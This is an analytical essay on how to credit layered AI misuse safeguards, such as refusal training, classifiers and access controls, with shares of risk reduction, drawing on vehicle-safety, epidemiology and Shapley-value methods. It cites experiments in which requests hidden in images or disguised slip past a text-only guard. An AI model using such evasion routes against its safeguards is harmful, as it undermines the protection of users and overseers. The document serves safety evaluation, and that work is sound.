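The calculation starts from recorded deaths and takes the technologies out of the car one by one, newest first. One of Kahane's examples begins with 100 drivers who died in frontal collisions with other vehicles. All of them wore seat belts, and their cars, from model year 2001, had air bags. Earlier studies by the agency had found that air bags cut the deaths of belted drivers in such crashes by 25.3%. Without air bags there would therefore have been 100 / (1 − 0.253), or about 134 deaths, so air bags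 saved 34 lives. The other two steps work the same way:

| Technology removed | Reduction in deaths | Deaths before removal | Deaths after removal | Lives saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Air bags | 25.3% | 100 | 134 | 34 |
| Seat belts | 42% | 134 | 231 | 97 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 12.1% | 231 | 263 | 32 |

Removing the newest technology first credits each one with what it added to a car that already had the older ones. Kahane generally dates a technology by the first model year in which at least half of new cars had it. That year is 1967 for steering columns that give way when the driver hits them, 1974 for three-point belts in the front outer seats, and 1992 for frontal air bags.

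If the three percentages held in any order, crediting air bags first and steering columns last would give air bags credit for 67 lives, belts 82 and steering columns 14. The total would still be 163, but air bags would get nearly twice as much credit as before and steering columns less than half as much.

Kahane gives a practical reason for not using another order. The agency estimates a technology's effect by comparing cars built just before it arrived with cars built just after, so the estimates already assume that the older technologies are present. Dividing the lives saved in proportion to what each technology does alone would require some vehicles with only the first technology and others with only the second, and for most technologies there are none. No car has both air bags and an old rigid steering column, so nobody can use crash data to measure how well air bags would work with one.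 But a developer of AI safeguards can build and test a missing combination.

The order isn't always clear, either. Many people started wearing belts only after their cars had air bags, and the crash records don't give the year a driver began wearing one. Kahane treats belts as the older technology for everyone.

Newer technologies can also replace older ones. Curtain air bags, which cover the side windows, may have led manufacturers to remove some of the padding that protected people's heads. Kahane's method still credits the padding with the benefit it provided before curtains were introduced, so it probably gives the padding too much credit and the curtains too little. It may even credit padding that is no longer in the car. Similarly, an old keyword filter could get undeserved credit if a developer retired it after installing a better classifier but kept counting its original risk reduction.

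The agency also publishes a figure for seat belts that doesn't depend on this order. Kahane compares the two figures for 2012 in the conference version of *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. If nobody had worn a belt that year but vehicles had otherwise stayed the same, 12,174 more people would have died. The sequence credits belts with 15,485 of the 27,621 lives that all the technologies saved. The sequential figure is higher because the model removes newer technologies such as stability control first, which leaves more potentially fatal crashes in which a belt could save someone. The 12,174 measures what belt use achieved in the cars then on the road. Kahane says the larger figure is meaningful mainly as part of a division of the total among all the technologies.

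### When decisions come one at a time

One order can be the right one if people make decisions in that order and each decision takes the earlier layers as given. Suppose a company with refusal training is deciding whether to add classifiers. The relevant figure is 15, regardless of what the classifiers might have done for a model that never refuses. Once the classifiers are running, the figure for adding access controls is also 15. If a developer hires a supplier to add a classifier to an existing stack, the supplier should get credit for what the classifier adds to that stack. If the law requires certain layers, a company that wants to know what its voluntary layers achieve should count them after the required ones.

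These figures apply to the decision to add each layer at the time. If the company later considers dropping refusal training, the relevant figure is the 5 by which risk would rise, not the 60 that refusal training removed when it was the only layer.

Even when the company is deciding what to add, evaluating layers one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose classifiers cause honest users enough trouble that the company will add them only if they remove at least 16 units of risk, and it will add access controls only if they remove at least 6. With refusal training in place, classifiers alone would remove 15 and access controls alone would remove 5, so a company that considers them separately rejects both. Together they would remove 30, which exceeds the combined minimum of 22. A company that might add both has to evaluate them as a pair, and their order then doesn't affect the decision.

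### Counts of stopped attempts

A company can end up crediting layers in a particular order without choosing to, if its systems record which layer stopped each harmful attempt. The totals depend on that order, even though they look like a direct measurement of each layer's contribution.

Suppose the log covers 1,000 harmful attempts. An input classifier blocks 800 of them. The model refuses 150 of the remaining 200, an output check stops 30, and 20 succeed. The classifier seems to have done more than five times as much as the model.

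Now suppose the model would have refused 900 of the 1,000 if it had received them all. It refused 150 of the attempts that got past the classifier, so it would also have refused 750 of the 800 that the classifier blocked. With the model first, only 50 of those 800 are left for the classifier:

| | Classifier first | Model first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stopped by the input classifier | 800 | 50 |
| Stopped by the model | 150 | 900 |
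| Stopped by the output check | 30 | 30 |
| Succeeded | 20 | 20 |

The same 20 attempts succeed either way. The log's counts are sequential contributions in the order the layers operate, with the number of attempts used as a proxy for risk. Whichever layer comes first gets the credit for the 750 attempts that both the classifier and the model would have stopped.

The developer can find the missing figure by sending the 800 blocked requests to the model offline and counting the refusals. The count doesn't give the classifier's leave-one-out contribution, because without the classifier, 50 more attempts would have reached the output check. That check might have stopped all of them or none. To measure the contribution, the developer would also have to run the output check on the model's answers to those 50 requests.

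Counting attempts introduces other errors. One attacker who rewords a blocked request 50 times adds 50 to the classifier's total. The counts also include stopped attempts that would have failed without any safeguards, because the request made no sense or the model couldn't do the task.

### Who produced the refusal?

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026) tested how far such counts can shift when the safeguard stays the same. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, they placed WildGuard, a text-only classifier, in front of two small open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B.

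When the guard blocks a request, the test software returns a fixed refusal message and never passes the request to the model, so no response can be both a guard block and a model refusal. The researchers counted the guard's blocks by searching for that exact message, then used another language model to identify refusals among the remaining responses. Anyone who has kept the responses from a similar experiment can separate the two in the same way, without new test runs.

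The guard's share of the refusals depended on what it could read:

| What the guard could read | Guard blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals per 100 requests | Guard's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None of the request, which was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

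Only the first two settings can occur in a deployed system. A real guard never receives the plain request behind a disguise, but a test can supply it by mistake. The researchers read the code of four other test systems and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the plain request next to the attack without marking which is which. They found no published result from those systems that this mistake had inflated.

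Zhang and colleagues chose this analysis after collecting the first data, which usually calls for some caution. They then registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new sets of responses, and both held. A repeat of the experiment gave nearly the same counts. The percentages still come from one guard and two small models, and a different pairing would have different percentages.

The researchers warn that the guard's share "apportions the refusals a pipeline emits, not the harm it prevents". In their results, the guard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised requests when it read them as sent, but attack success was only 9 to 20 percentage points lower than with no guard, and the 9-point difference was not statistically significant. Depending on the model and the disguise, only about one-third to two-thirds of the blocks prevented a successful attack, and the rest stopped requests that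 would have failed anyway.

Counting the attacks the guard blocks puts it first in the order and credits it with everything it catches. Measuring the fall in attack success puts it after the model, because the comparison is with a model that can already refuse.

The gap between the share of requests a guard blocks and the drop in attack success it produces depends on the model behind it. The researchers also tested an image-reading guard on plain requests that appeared only as pictures of text. Qwen3-VL-8B refuses most such requests by itself, so although the guard blocked 99 of 100, attack success fell only from 6% to zero. Pixtral-12B answers many of them, and the same guard lowered its attack success from 60% to 2%.

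A guard that blocks nothing can also look effective if the model behind it refuses enough requests. When 100 requests were placed in images, a text-only guard blocked none of them, but InternVL3-8B, the model behind it, refused 91. On Pixtral-12B, attack success was 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, about the same as without a guard.

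## The Shapley value, an average over every order

In the invented example, refusal training (T) gets credit for removing from 5 to 60 units of risk, depending on the order. Someone with no reason to prefer one order can weight all six equally and average each safeguard's credit. The result is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

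The six credits for refusal training are 60, 60, 15, 5, 55 and 5, an average of 33.3. The classifiers (C) average 43.3 and access controls (A) average 13.3. The three averages add up to 90 because the credits in each order add up to 90.

The usual formula gets the same figures from combinations instead of orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every combination S that doesn't include layer i. |S| is the number of layers in S, and n is the number in the full stack. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in S come before i. With three layers, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two combinations with one layer, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others. Each position in the order therefore has a third of the weight:

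| Layer | Credit in first place | Average credit in second place | Credit in last place | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T | 60 | 35 | 5 | 33.3 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 25 | 43.3 |
| A | 10 | 15 | 15 | 13.3 |

The Shapley value ranks refusal training well above access controls, but leave-one-out ranked it below them, at 5 against 15. Leave-one-out counts only the credit a safeguard gets when it is added last, and refusal training reduces risk least in that position.

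If each layer blocks a fixed set of attempts, the Shapley value splits the credit for each attempt equally among the layers that would have stopped it. Of the 1,000 attempts in the log, an input classifier would block 800 and the model would refuse 900, with 750 in both groups. The classifier gets credit for the 50 that only it would stop plus half of the 750, or 425. The model gets 150 plus 375, or 525. Counting the blocks recorded in the log would instead give the classifier 800 and the model 150.

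### Four axioms

Shapley justified the rule by listing properties that a fair division should have and proving that only one rule has them all. Textbooks usually list four such axioms. For safeguards, they are:

- *Full distribution*: the shares add up to the risk reduction of the full stack.
- *Symmetry*: two layers that add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same share.
- *Zero for a layer that never contributes*: a layer gets nothing if adding it never changes the risk, whatever else is in force.
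- *Additivity*: if the total risk is the sum of two kinds, such as biological and cyber misuse, a layer's share of the total reduction is the sum of its shares for each kind.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley himself listed three axioms, because he combined full distribution and the zero rule into one.

The zero rule is the hardest to dispute, partly because it covers so little. Rass and Pinzger (2023), in *Incentive-Based Software Security*, propose using the Shapley value to pay programmers small bonuses for making a product more secure. They point out that only someone who is "universally useless" gets nothing, since a programmer who adds nothing to one team may still help another. Likewise, a layer that adds nothing to the full stack still gets credit if it would stop something were another layer missing.

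The rule also withholds credit only from layers that add nothing to v as measured. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) gives an example from machine learning, where researchers use the Shapley value to work out which inputs matter most to a model. The model adds two inputs and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. If v is the share of the output's variation that a set of inputs can explain, a correlation of 0.8 gives the unused input 16% of the credit.

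Something similar could happen if a developer estimated v by comparing customers instead of running experiments. A layer that did nothing would seem to reduce misuse if only well-vetted customers had it, and no rule for dividing the credit can correct that error.

Symmetry is compelling if v contains everything that matters to the question. Suppose two classifiers remove the same risk in every combination, but one blocks five times as much legitimate work. Equal shares fairly describe how much risk each removed, but they are a poor guide to which one to fund. And few companies already running one of the classifiers would agree to pay the supplier of the other for half of the overlap.

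Full distribution, the requirement that the shares add up to the total, matters only to someone who has decided to divide that total. In *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham motivate this requirement with a group in which every member is essential. Each member's marginal contribution is then the entire winnings, and the group can't pay everyone that much. A safety report doesn't have this constraint. If losing either of two layers would bring back 100 units of risk, the report can correctly list 100 units for each.

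Il Idrissi and colleagues nonetheless consider full distribution the one essential axiom when explaining a model, because it ties the shares to the quantity under study. They think the other axioms do little to justify the Shapley value in their field. For safeguards, their view seems too dismissive of the zero rule, but they are right that choosing v matters more than choosing how to divide it.

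Additivity is the most contestable axiom. It rules out dividing the total in proportion to what each layer removes alone. Suppose layer 1 removes 30 units of biological risk alone, layer 2 removes 10, and together they remove 40. Against cyber risk, each removes 10 alone, and together they also remove 10. Dividing the reduction in each risk proportionally and adding the results gives layer 1 a share of 35 and layer 2 a share of 15. Dividing the combined 50 units in one step gives 33.3 and 16.7, so the layers' credit would depend on whether the developer reported the two risks together or separately. The Shapley value gives 35 and 15 either way.

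This is a good reason to want additivity when R measures expected harm, since expected harms add up. It doesn't apply when R is the probability of at least one catastrophe, because the chances of a biological and a cyber catastrophe don't simply add up.

But the Shapley value can be derived without assuming additivity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives the same rule from full distribution, symmetry and a condition called *strong monotonicity*. For safeguards, this condition means that if a layer comes to remove at least as much risk as before in every combination, its share must not fall. That is easier to accept than additivity, since it would be strange to improve a classifier in every combination and see its credit go down. Young's proof covers cases in which groups never lose by combining, which excludes redundant layers, but the result also holds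 without that restriction.

### Dividends

The *dividend* of a group of layers is the part of the risk reduction that appears only when the whole group is present, beyond what its smaller groups explain. The dividend of a single layer is its solo contribution, and the dividend of a pair is its interaction. For all three layers, subtract the smaller dividends from the total:

90 − (60 + 60 + 10 − 45 − 5 + 15) = −5

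Adding refusal training reduces the interaction between C and A from +15 to +10, and this change of −5 is the three-way dividend.

Economists call these figures Harsanyi dividends, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. The Shapley value divides each one equally among the layers in its group:

| Group | Dividend | To T | To C | To A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T | 60 | 60 | | |
| C | 60 | | 60 | |
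| A | 10 | | | 10 |
| T and C | −45 | −22.5 | −22.5 | |
| T and A | −5 | −2.5 | | −2.5 |
| C and A | 15 | | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| T, C and A | −5 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Sum | 90 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

The other rules treat the same dividends differently. Solo contributions leave out every dividend shared by two or more layers. Leave-one-out counts each shared dividend in full for every member, so refusal training gets 60 − 45 − 5 − 5 = 5. Crediting in sequence gives each shared dividend to whichever member comes last.

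Dividends also show why the four axioms allow only one rule. Suppose 15 units of risk disappear when C and A are both in force, and none otherwise. T never contributes, so it gets nothing. C and A are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and since all 15 units must be distributed, each gets 7.5. The same argument determines the division for any group and any dividend, positive or negative.

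Every possible table of v is a sum of simple cases like this one, with one case for each group. By additivity, the shares in the whole table must be the sums of the shares in the simple cases, so at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms. The average over all orders satisfies them, so it is that rule.

### Averages with other weights

Dropping the symmetry requirement allows many more rules, and Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families. In one, each order gets its own probability. In the other, the members of each group split its dividend in fixed proportions that may be unequal. The shares add up to the total in both families, and the Shapley value is the case with equal weights.

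A developer might restrict the average to orders that make sense for its safeguards. If no version of the product will lack refusal training, the average includes only the two orders that start with T. If bans are pointless until the classifiers can flag accounts, it includes only the three orders in which C comes before A.

| Orders included | T | C | A | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All six | 33.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 | 90 |
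| T first | 60 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| C before A | 26.7 | 45 | 18.3 | 90 |

Il Idrissi and colleagues cite a similar method from machine learning, published by Frye and colleagues in 2020, that changes the probabilities of the orders to reflect which inputs cause which. Il Idrissi and colleagues also note that the Shapley value's equal probabilities have maximum entropy, meaning that they favor no order over another. That is a reasonable default for someone with no information, but most developers know something about how their layers depend on each other.

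The *Banzhaf value*, named after a lawyer who studied voting power, averages what a layer adds to each combination of the others, weighting every combination equally and ignoring order. For refusal training, that is (60 + 15 + 55 + 5) / 4 = 33.75. The classifiers get 43.75 and access controls 13.75. A full factorial test measures this average, so a developer that runs one gets the Banzhaf values without extra work.

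The three values add up to 91.25, not 90. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a pair half of the pair's dividend, but it gives each member of a group of three only a quarter of the group's dividend. A quarter of the −5 is therefore left unassigned, which makes the sum 1.25 too high.

The gap is small here because the three-way dividend is small. If ten layers removed 100 units, but only when all ten were present, each would have a Banzhaf value of about 0.2, and the ten values would add up to about 2 of the 100 units. The Shapley value would give each layer 10. The Banzhaf values can be scaled up to the right total, but the scaled version is no longer additive.

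*Power Indices and Security Investment Game*, an undated research poster, compares the voting versions of the two values as guides for dividing a budget among the assets in a computer network. Shapley's version allocated money more efficiently in virtually all scenarios, but the two began to tie as measurement noise increased. The experiments tested where to spend money, not how to divide credit afterwards, so they give little reason to prefer either value for a stack of safeguards.

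### From games to disease, bank capital and security controls

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) described the value as an "unbiased measure" of what a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random. Its examples were economic, such as dividing a harvest between a landlord and the peasants who work the land.

Epidemiologists arrived at the same average when dividing cases of disease among their causes. Cox applied the Shapley value to attributable risk in 1985. In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging the sequential attributable fractions over every order, and in 1997 Land and Gefeller explained the connection to game theory.

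*An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke, 2009) compares several methods on data from a US health survey of 2,217 people aged 40 or over, 279 of whom reported coronary heart disease, angina or a heart attack. The table gives the percentage of cases attributed to each of seven risk factors. The first column uses a standard formula that treats each factor separately, and the next two remove the factors in opposite orders.

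| Risk factor | Separately | Age first, diabetes last | Diabetes first, age last | Average of all 5,040 orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Age 60 or over | 65.2 | 54.0 | 13.3 | 30.9 |
| Male sex | 33.6 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| High blood pressure | 50.9 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| High total cholesterol | 33.8 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Low HDL cholesterol | 21.8 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| Smoking | 34.1 | 3.9 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
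| Diabetes | 20.4 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Sum | 259.8 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

When the seven factors are treated separately, the cases attributed to them add up to more than two and a half times the actual number. Correcting that formula for the other factors still left a sum of 194 percent. Rückinger and colleagues recommend the average as giving the most plausible results. Their table is strong evidence against adding up the separate figures, but it doesn't support averaging in particular, since any single order also gives a total of 90.3 percent.

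The averages also depend on which factors are included. When the researchers left out high blood pressure, the share attributed to age rose from 30.9% to 37.4%. The method had spread slowly. Of the 46 papers that had cited Eide's original article by September 2008, only 20 applied the method.

Banks have a similar problem with the capital they hold against losses. One trading desk's losses often coincide with another's gains, so the whole bank usually carries less risk than the sum of its desks' risks. Managers still want to charge each desk for its share of the capital. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025), by Scaringi and Bianchetti, who worked on the problem at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, compares the common methods and concludes that the Shapley value is the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, representation of risk and the amount of computation required.

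Scaringi and Bianchetti also had to deal with negative shares. Suppose one desk carries a risk of 10 alone and a smaller desk carries 4, but their trades offset each other, so together they carry only 5. The Shapley value assigns 5.5 to the first desk and −0.5 to the smaller one. Scaringi and Bianchetti accept that this is theoretically valid but find it awkward in practice, and they propose adjustments that remove the negative shares without changing the total.

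Ho, Zhang and Brucker (2026), in *Explainable Security Investment*, adapt the idea to cybersecurity to help security teams explain to non-technical colleagues why a company chose a particular set of controls. They considered applying the Shapley value directly to the risk reduction, but the dividends tend to be negative when that is undesirable, which makes the results hard to interpret. Their metric instead combines two factors that capture each control's marginal impact, and it guarantees non-negative dividends when combining groups of controls significantly increases security. They also provide a fast algorithm for approximating the metric.

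Adding classifiers to refusal training raises the risk reduction from 60 to 75, yet the pair has a dividend of −45. The negative dividend means that the two layers overlap, but a manager could easily take it to mean that they interfere with each other. The −45 follows from v, the measured risk reduction, so any metric that makes it zero or positive has to divide something other than v. For a developer that wants shares of the measured risk reduction, explaining the negative dividend seems better than changing the quantity being divided.

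A safeguard can take part in negative dividends and still receive a positive share. Refusal training takes part in three negative dividends, and its only positive dividend is its own, but its share is still 33.3.

### The same split for opposite cases

When two layers together remove 100 units of risk, the Shapley value credits each with 50, whether either layer could remove all 100 alone or neither removes any without the other. A developer could safely drop one layer in the first case but would lose all the protection in the second.

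As a matter of fairness, the equal split is hard to fault. Nothing in v distinguishes one layer from the other in either situation, so any other split would be arbitrary. The difference between the two situations is in the dividends:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Either is enough | 100 | 100 | −100 | 50 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

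The Shapley value loses this information because it reduces 2ⁿ values of v to n shares, as Il Idrissi and colleagues point out for machine learning. Nobody can tell from the shares alone whether a layer is replaceable, but a developer can avoid this problem by publishing the interactions as well.

### Stacks nobody would run

Refusal training's share of 33.3 comes from four comparisons, each involving a stack without refusal training. Comparing refusal training alone with no safeguards contributes 20 of the 33.3 units. A reader could fairly ask why a combination no company would release should affect the credit for the stack that was released.

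Measuring what a layer contributed requires a comparison with a stack that lacks it, so leave-one-out relies on hypothetical stacks too. Epidemiologists accept stranger comparisons. For example, Rückinger and colleagues calculated averages that include populations in which nobody is over 60 and nobody is male.

This reply justifies hypothetical comparisons in general, but the Shapley value depends on those furthest from real use, where estimates are worst. Suppose the risk with no safeguards is 130 instead of 100 and every other measurement stays the same. Each layer's credit for coming first rises by 30, so each Shapley value rises by 10. The value for access controls goes from 13.3 to 23.3, although nobody has learned anything new about them. The leave-one-out contributions don't change.

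Checking the sum of the shares does not reveal such errors, because the shares always add up to whatever total the measurements imply. One precaution is to average only over orders that start with refusal training. All of the extra 30 units then go to refusal training, and the shares of the classifiers and access controls stay at 20 and 10.

Testing hypothetical combinations is much easier in some fields than in others. Under Rass and Pinzger's payment scheme, v is the share of security requirements that a group of programmers has met. To calculate v for a team that never existed, a company can copy its members' changes into a new version of the software and rerun the tests. Retraining a frontier model without its refusals is far more expensive.

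### Credit for a layer nobody would miss

In the SAFESHIELD test, removing the output check left the attack success rate unchanged, but the Shapley value still credits that check with 4.9 points of the 16.25-point reduction and the input check with 11.4. Anyone deciding whether to keep the output check could reasonably object to paying for a 4.9-point reduction that would remain without it.

Shapley gave an example of this case. A left glove and a right glove sell for a dollar as a pair, and a single glove is worthless. If one person owns a left glove and two others each own a right one, the Shapley value gives the left glove's owner about 67 cents and each of the others about 17 cents, even though removing one right glove would not reduce the total. In a competitive market, the surplus of right gloves would push their price down to zero.

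Shapley defended the 17 cents as credit for bargaining power. When a market has too many sellers, some of them could agree to withdraw, which would raise the price for the rest. That defence doesn't apply to safeguards, because they don't bargain.

A better defence is that the other layer may fail. The output check removes 9.75 points only when the input check is absent, so its expected contribution is 9.75 points times the probability that the input check is absent. Setting that probability to one half gives the Shapley value of 4.9.

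If the input check is down 1% of the time, the output check is worth only about 0.1 points as a backup. If attackers are likely to find a way around the input check, the output check could be worth far more. A developer with a rough estimate of either probability can do better than the Shapley value, which doesn't account for how often layers fail.

### Layers that do harm

A Shapley value can be negative only if a layer raises the risk in at least one combination. This happened in Lee and colleagues' simulated nuclear control room when Claude Haiku 4.5 played the operators. The safety adviser and the guardrails each lowered the attack success rate by 4.9 points when added first but raised it by 9.8 when added second, so each has a Shapley value of about −2.5. With so few sessions, these negative values could easily be due to chance.

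If the figures were accurate, though, the negative values would be correct. The two defences together would have made the plant less safe, and both would have contributed equally. Replacing negative shares with zero would hide this, and the shares would no longer add up to the total. A bank may have good practical reasons to adjust a desk's charge, but a safety team needs to know when a layer increases risk.

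A more serious problem is that the Shapley value can give a harmful layer a positive share. Suppose a layer removes 30 units of risk alone but adds 10 units when another layer is already in force. With only these two layers in the stack, its Shapley value is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10. Yet removing the layer would make the product safer, and leave-one-out correctly gives it a value of −10.

### Sampling the orders

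Ten layers can come in more than 3.6 million orders, but an exact calculation needs only 1,024 values of R, one for each combination of layers, and a laptop can do the arithmetic in well under a second. Measuring R takes much more work. With 20 layers, there are more than a million combinations to measure.

The usual way to avoid calculating every order is to draw orders at random, measure the risk after adding each layer, and average each layer's credit across the sampled orders. Scaringi and Bianchetti trace this method to work by Mann and Shapley in 1960. They recommend switching to it once a bank has many business units, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of units for the exact method but only linearly for sampling. Ferguson and O’Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, include random sampling of orders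 in their software for studies with many risk factors.

Fifty random orders of ten layers pass through at most 452 combinations, a little under half of the 1,024 possible. Fifty orders of 20 layers pass through at most 952, less than a thousandth of the total. A bank can calculate the risk of each group of desks from data it already has, but a developer has to attack each combination of layers to measure its risk, so even a few hundred may be too many.

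Sampling also adds error. The classifiers' six credits in the invented example have a standard deviation of 22.5, so an average over 100 random orders would have a standard error of about 2.2. Halving that error would take 400 orders. The shares from any sample add up to exactly 90, so the sum can't show whether the sample was large enough.

Pairing each order with its reverse often makes the estimate much more accurate. An interaction between two layers is credited to one layer in the first order and to the other in the reverse, so averaging the two orders splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. If no group of three or more layers has a dividend, one order and its reverse give the exact answer, which for ten layers requires evaluating only 20 combinations.

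In the invented example, averaging the credit from the order T, C, A and its reverse gives 32.5 for refusal training, 45 for the classifiers and 12.5 for access controls. The exact Shapley values are 33.3, 43.3 and 13.3, and the differences come from the three-way dividend of −5.

The heart disease figures allow a check on real data, because the two orders that Rückinger and colleagues published are the reverse of each other:

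| Risk factor | Average of the two orders | Average of all 5,040 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age 60 or over | 33.7 | 30.9 |
| Male sex | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| High blood pressure | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| High total cholesterol | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Low HDL cholesterol | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Smoking | 12.4 | 11.4 |
| Diabetes | 6.2 | 5.4 |

Estimates from just two of the 5,040 orders are within three percentage points of the full average for every factor, and they rank all seven factors the same way. Safeguards may have larger three-way dividends than these risk factors do. A developer can check by measuring a second order and its reverse. A large difference between the estimates from the two pairs would mean that groups of three or more layers matter.

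## Whether each layer has a share of its own

The Shapley value credits refusal training (T) with 33.3 of the 90 units of risk that the invented stack removes. Other rules credit it with as little as 5 or as much as 60. It is tempting to think that one of these figures is the layer's real share and that the others are mistakes. That would require four things to be true:

1. Every combination of layers has one definite risk.
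2. The stack divides into layers in one natural way.
3. There is one right scale for measuring the reduction.
4. Once the measurements are in, they leave only one rule for dividing the total.

All four can hold for a very simple stack. For the stacks around frontier models, all four are doubtful.

### A risk for every combination

When engineers switched off one classifier in the BARBICAN gateway, between 12 and 674 decisions changed, depending on what happened to the requests it would have handled. A developer can remove this ambiguity by specifying what happens to those requests when the classifier is off. Refusal training is harder to assess this way, because it isn't clear what would count as its absence.

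Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level you compare it with, and W is the background, which stays the same. Often C₀ is just the absence of the cause, but Northcott points out that "absence" makes little sense for some causes, such as temperature. The same is true of refusal training, because any model has some tendency to comply or refuse, whatever its training, so there is no zero level to use as C₀.

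In the invented example, the classifiers (C) and access controls (A) leave a risk of 15 without refusal training. Suppose the developer tests this with a copy of the model saved before refusal training, which is also worse at hacking, and measures a risk of 12. The developer then retrains the finished model to comply and measures 20. Compared with the full stack's risk of 10, the leave-one-out contribution of refusal training is 2 using the earlier copy and 10 using the retrained model. Both measurements could be accurate, and more testing wouldn't show which is the risk "without refusal training".

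Epidemiologists have objected to comparisons like this. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (Erren and Morfeld, 2011) criticises an estimate of how many British cancers are due to shift work, partly because it compares Britain with a "utopian" society that has no shift work. Nobody has said how such a society would organise its work, so the estimate is hard to interpret. A frontier model on general release with no safeguards is almost as unrealistic. The risk would depend on how quickly attackers noticed and how soon somebody forced the company to withdraw the model.

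### How many layers there are

Suppose refusal training and the classifiers would each remove all the risk on its own. The Shapley value then gives each 50% of the credit. But the classifiers might consist of two programs, and an auditor could reasonably count those as two layers.

| How the auditor counts the classifiers | Refusal training | Classifiers in total |
|---|---:|---:|
| As one layer | 50% | 50% |
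| As two layers, either of which is enough | 33% | 67% |
| As two layers that only work together | 67% | 33% |

If either program is enough, the stack has three interchangeable layers and each gets a third of the credit. If the programs only work together, refusal training gets the credit unless both programs come before it, which happens in a third of the orders, so its share is two-thirds.

In all three rows, the remaining risk is zero, and so is the leave-one-out contribution of refusal training. The difference in credit grows with the number of parts. Ten classifiers that are each enough alone would get 91% of the credit between them, compared with 9% for ten that only work together.

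An input classifier and a separate output classifier may each be able to stop the same attempt. Anthropic's two-stage cyber screening, in which a probe that uses little compute selects what a second model examines, is closer to a case where the parts only work together.

The closest parallel in epidemiology is how finely researchers classify people's exposure to a hazard. Erren and Morfeld cite an example in which researchers applied Swedish results to the United States and attributed 25% of cases to an exposure when they used two categories, but 15% when they used three. The coarser categories produced an error that better data corrected. But splitting the classifiers doesn't make the description of the stack more accurate, because both counts are already accurate.

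The purpose of dividing the credit sometimes determines what counts as one layer. If a developer is dividing a payment among suppliers, each supplier's product is one layer, however many programs it contains. A general statement that classifiers provide 67% of the protection has no such purpose to determine how the layers should be counted.

### Absolute and logarithmic shares

Even with agreed layers and agreed risks, the shares depend on the scale. To divide proportional reductions instead of absolute ones, replace v(S) with the logarithm of R(no layers) / R(S) and calculate the Shapley value as before. For the invented example, this gives

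| Layer | Share on the absolute scale | Share on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| T | 37% | 29% |
| C | 48% | 48% |
| A | 15% | 23% |

The full stack cuts the risk tenfold. On the logarithmic scale, refusal training accounts for a factor of 1.97, the classifiers for 3.00 and access controls for 1.69, and these multiply to 10 apart from rounding.

Access controls get more credit on this scale because they often act late, when little risk is left. In the order T, C, A, refusal training lowers the risk from 100 to 40 and access controls lower it from 25 to 10. The first drop is four times as large in absolute terms, but both divide the risk by 2.5, so the logarithmic scale gives them equal credit.

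As with interactions, the absolute scale suits questions about expected harm, and the logarithmic scale suits claims about proportional cuts. The logarithmic scale gives each layer the same credit whatever the order, if each layer lets through a fixed fraction of whatever reaches it. But it fails when a combination removes all the risk, as in the example with the split classifiers, because the logarithm is then infinite.

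Some other choices of scale are easier to miss, such as whether to measure disease by its rate, meaning new cases per person per year, or by the risk of ever getting it. Lee and Wu (2023) use the rate in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*. They point out that smokers and non-smokers all die eventually, so over a long enough period smoking would account for none of the risk of death. Two researchers who followed people for different lengths of time could therefore attribute different shares to the same cause.

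The same problem arises if R is the probability of at least one serious incident in a year. Suppose a company expects three incidents a year without safeguards. One layer prevents two, and a second layer prevents the third. If R is instead the expected number of incidents, the shares are 67% and 33% under every rule, because the layers don't interact.

If incidents occur independently, the probability of at least one is 95% with no layers, 63% with only the first layer, 86% with only the second, and zero with both. On this scale the layers interact strongly, so the reduction credited to each depends on which is added first, which wasn't true before. Their Shapley shares change only slightly, to 62% and 38%.

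### Whether the measurements fix the rule

Suppose everyone agrees about the layers, the scale and every value of R. *Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) examines how much the division of credit can still vary when there are two causes. Its running example is a customer who sees an advertisement with Colin Kaepernick and later one with Serena Williams.

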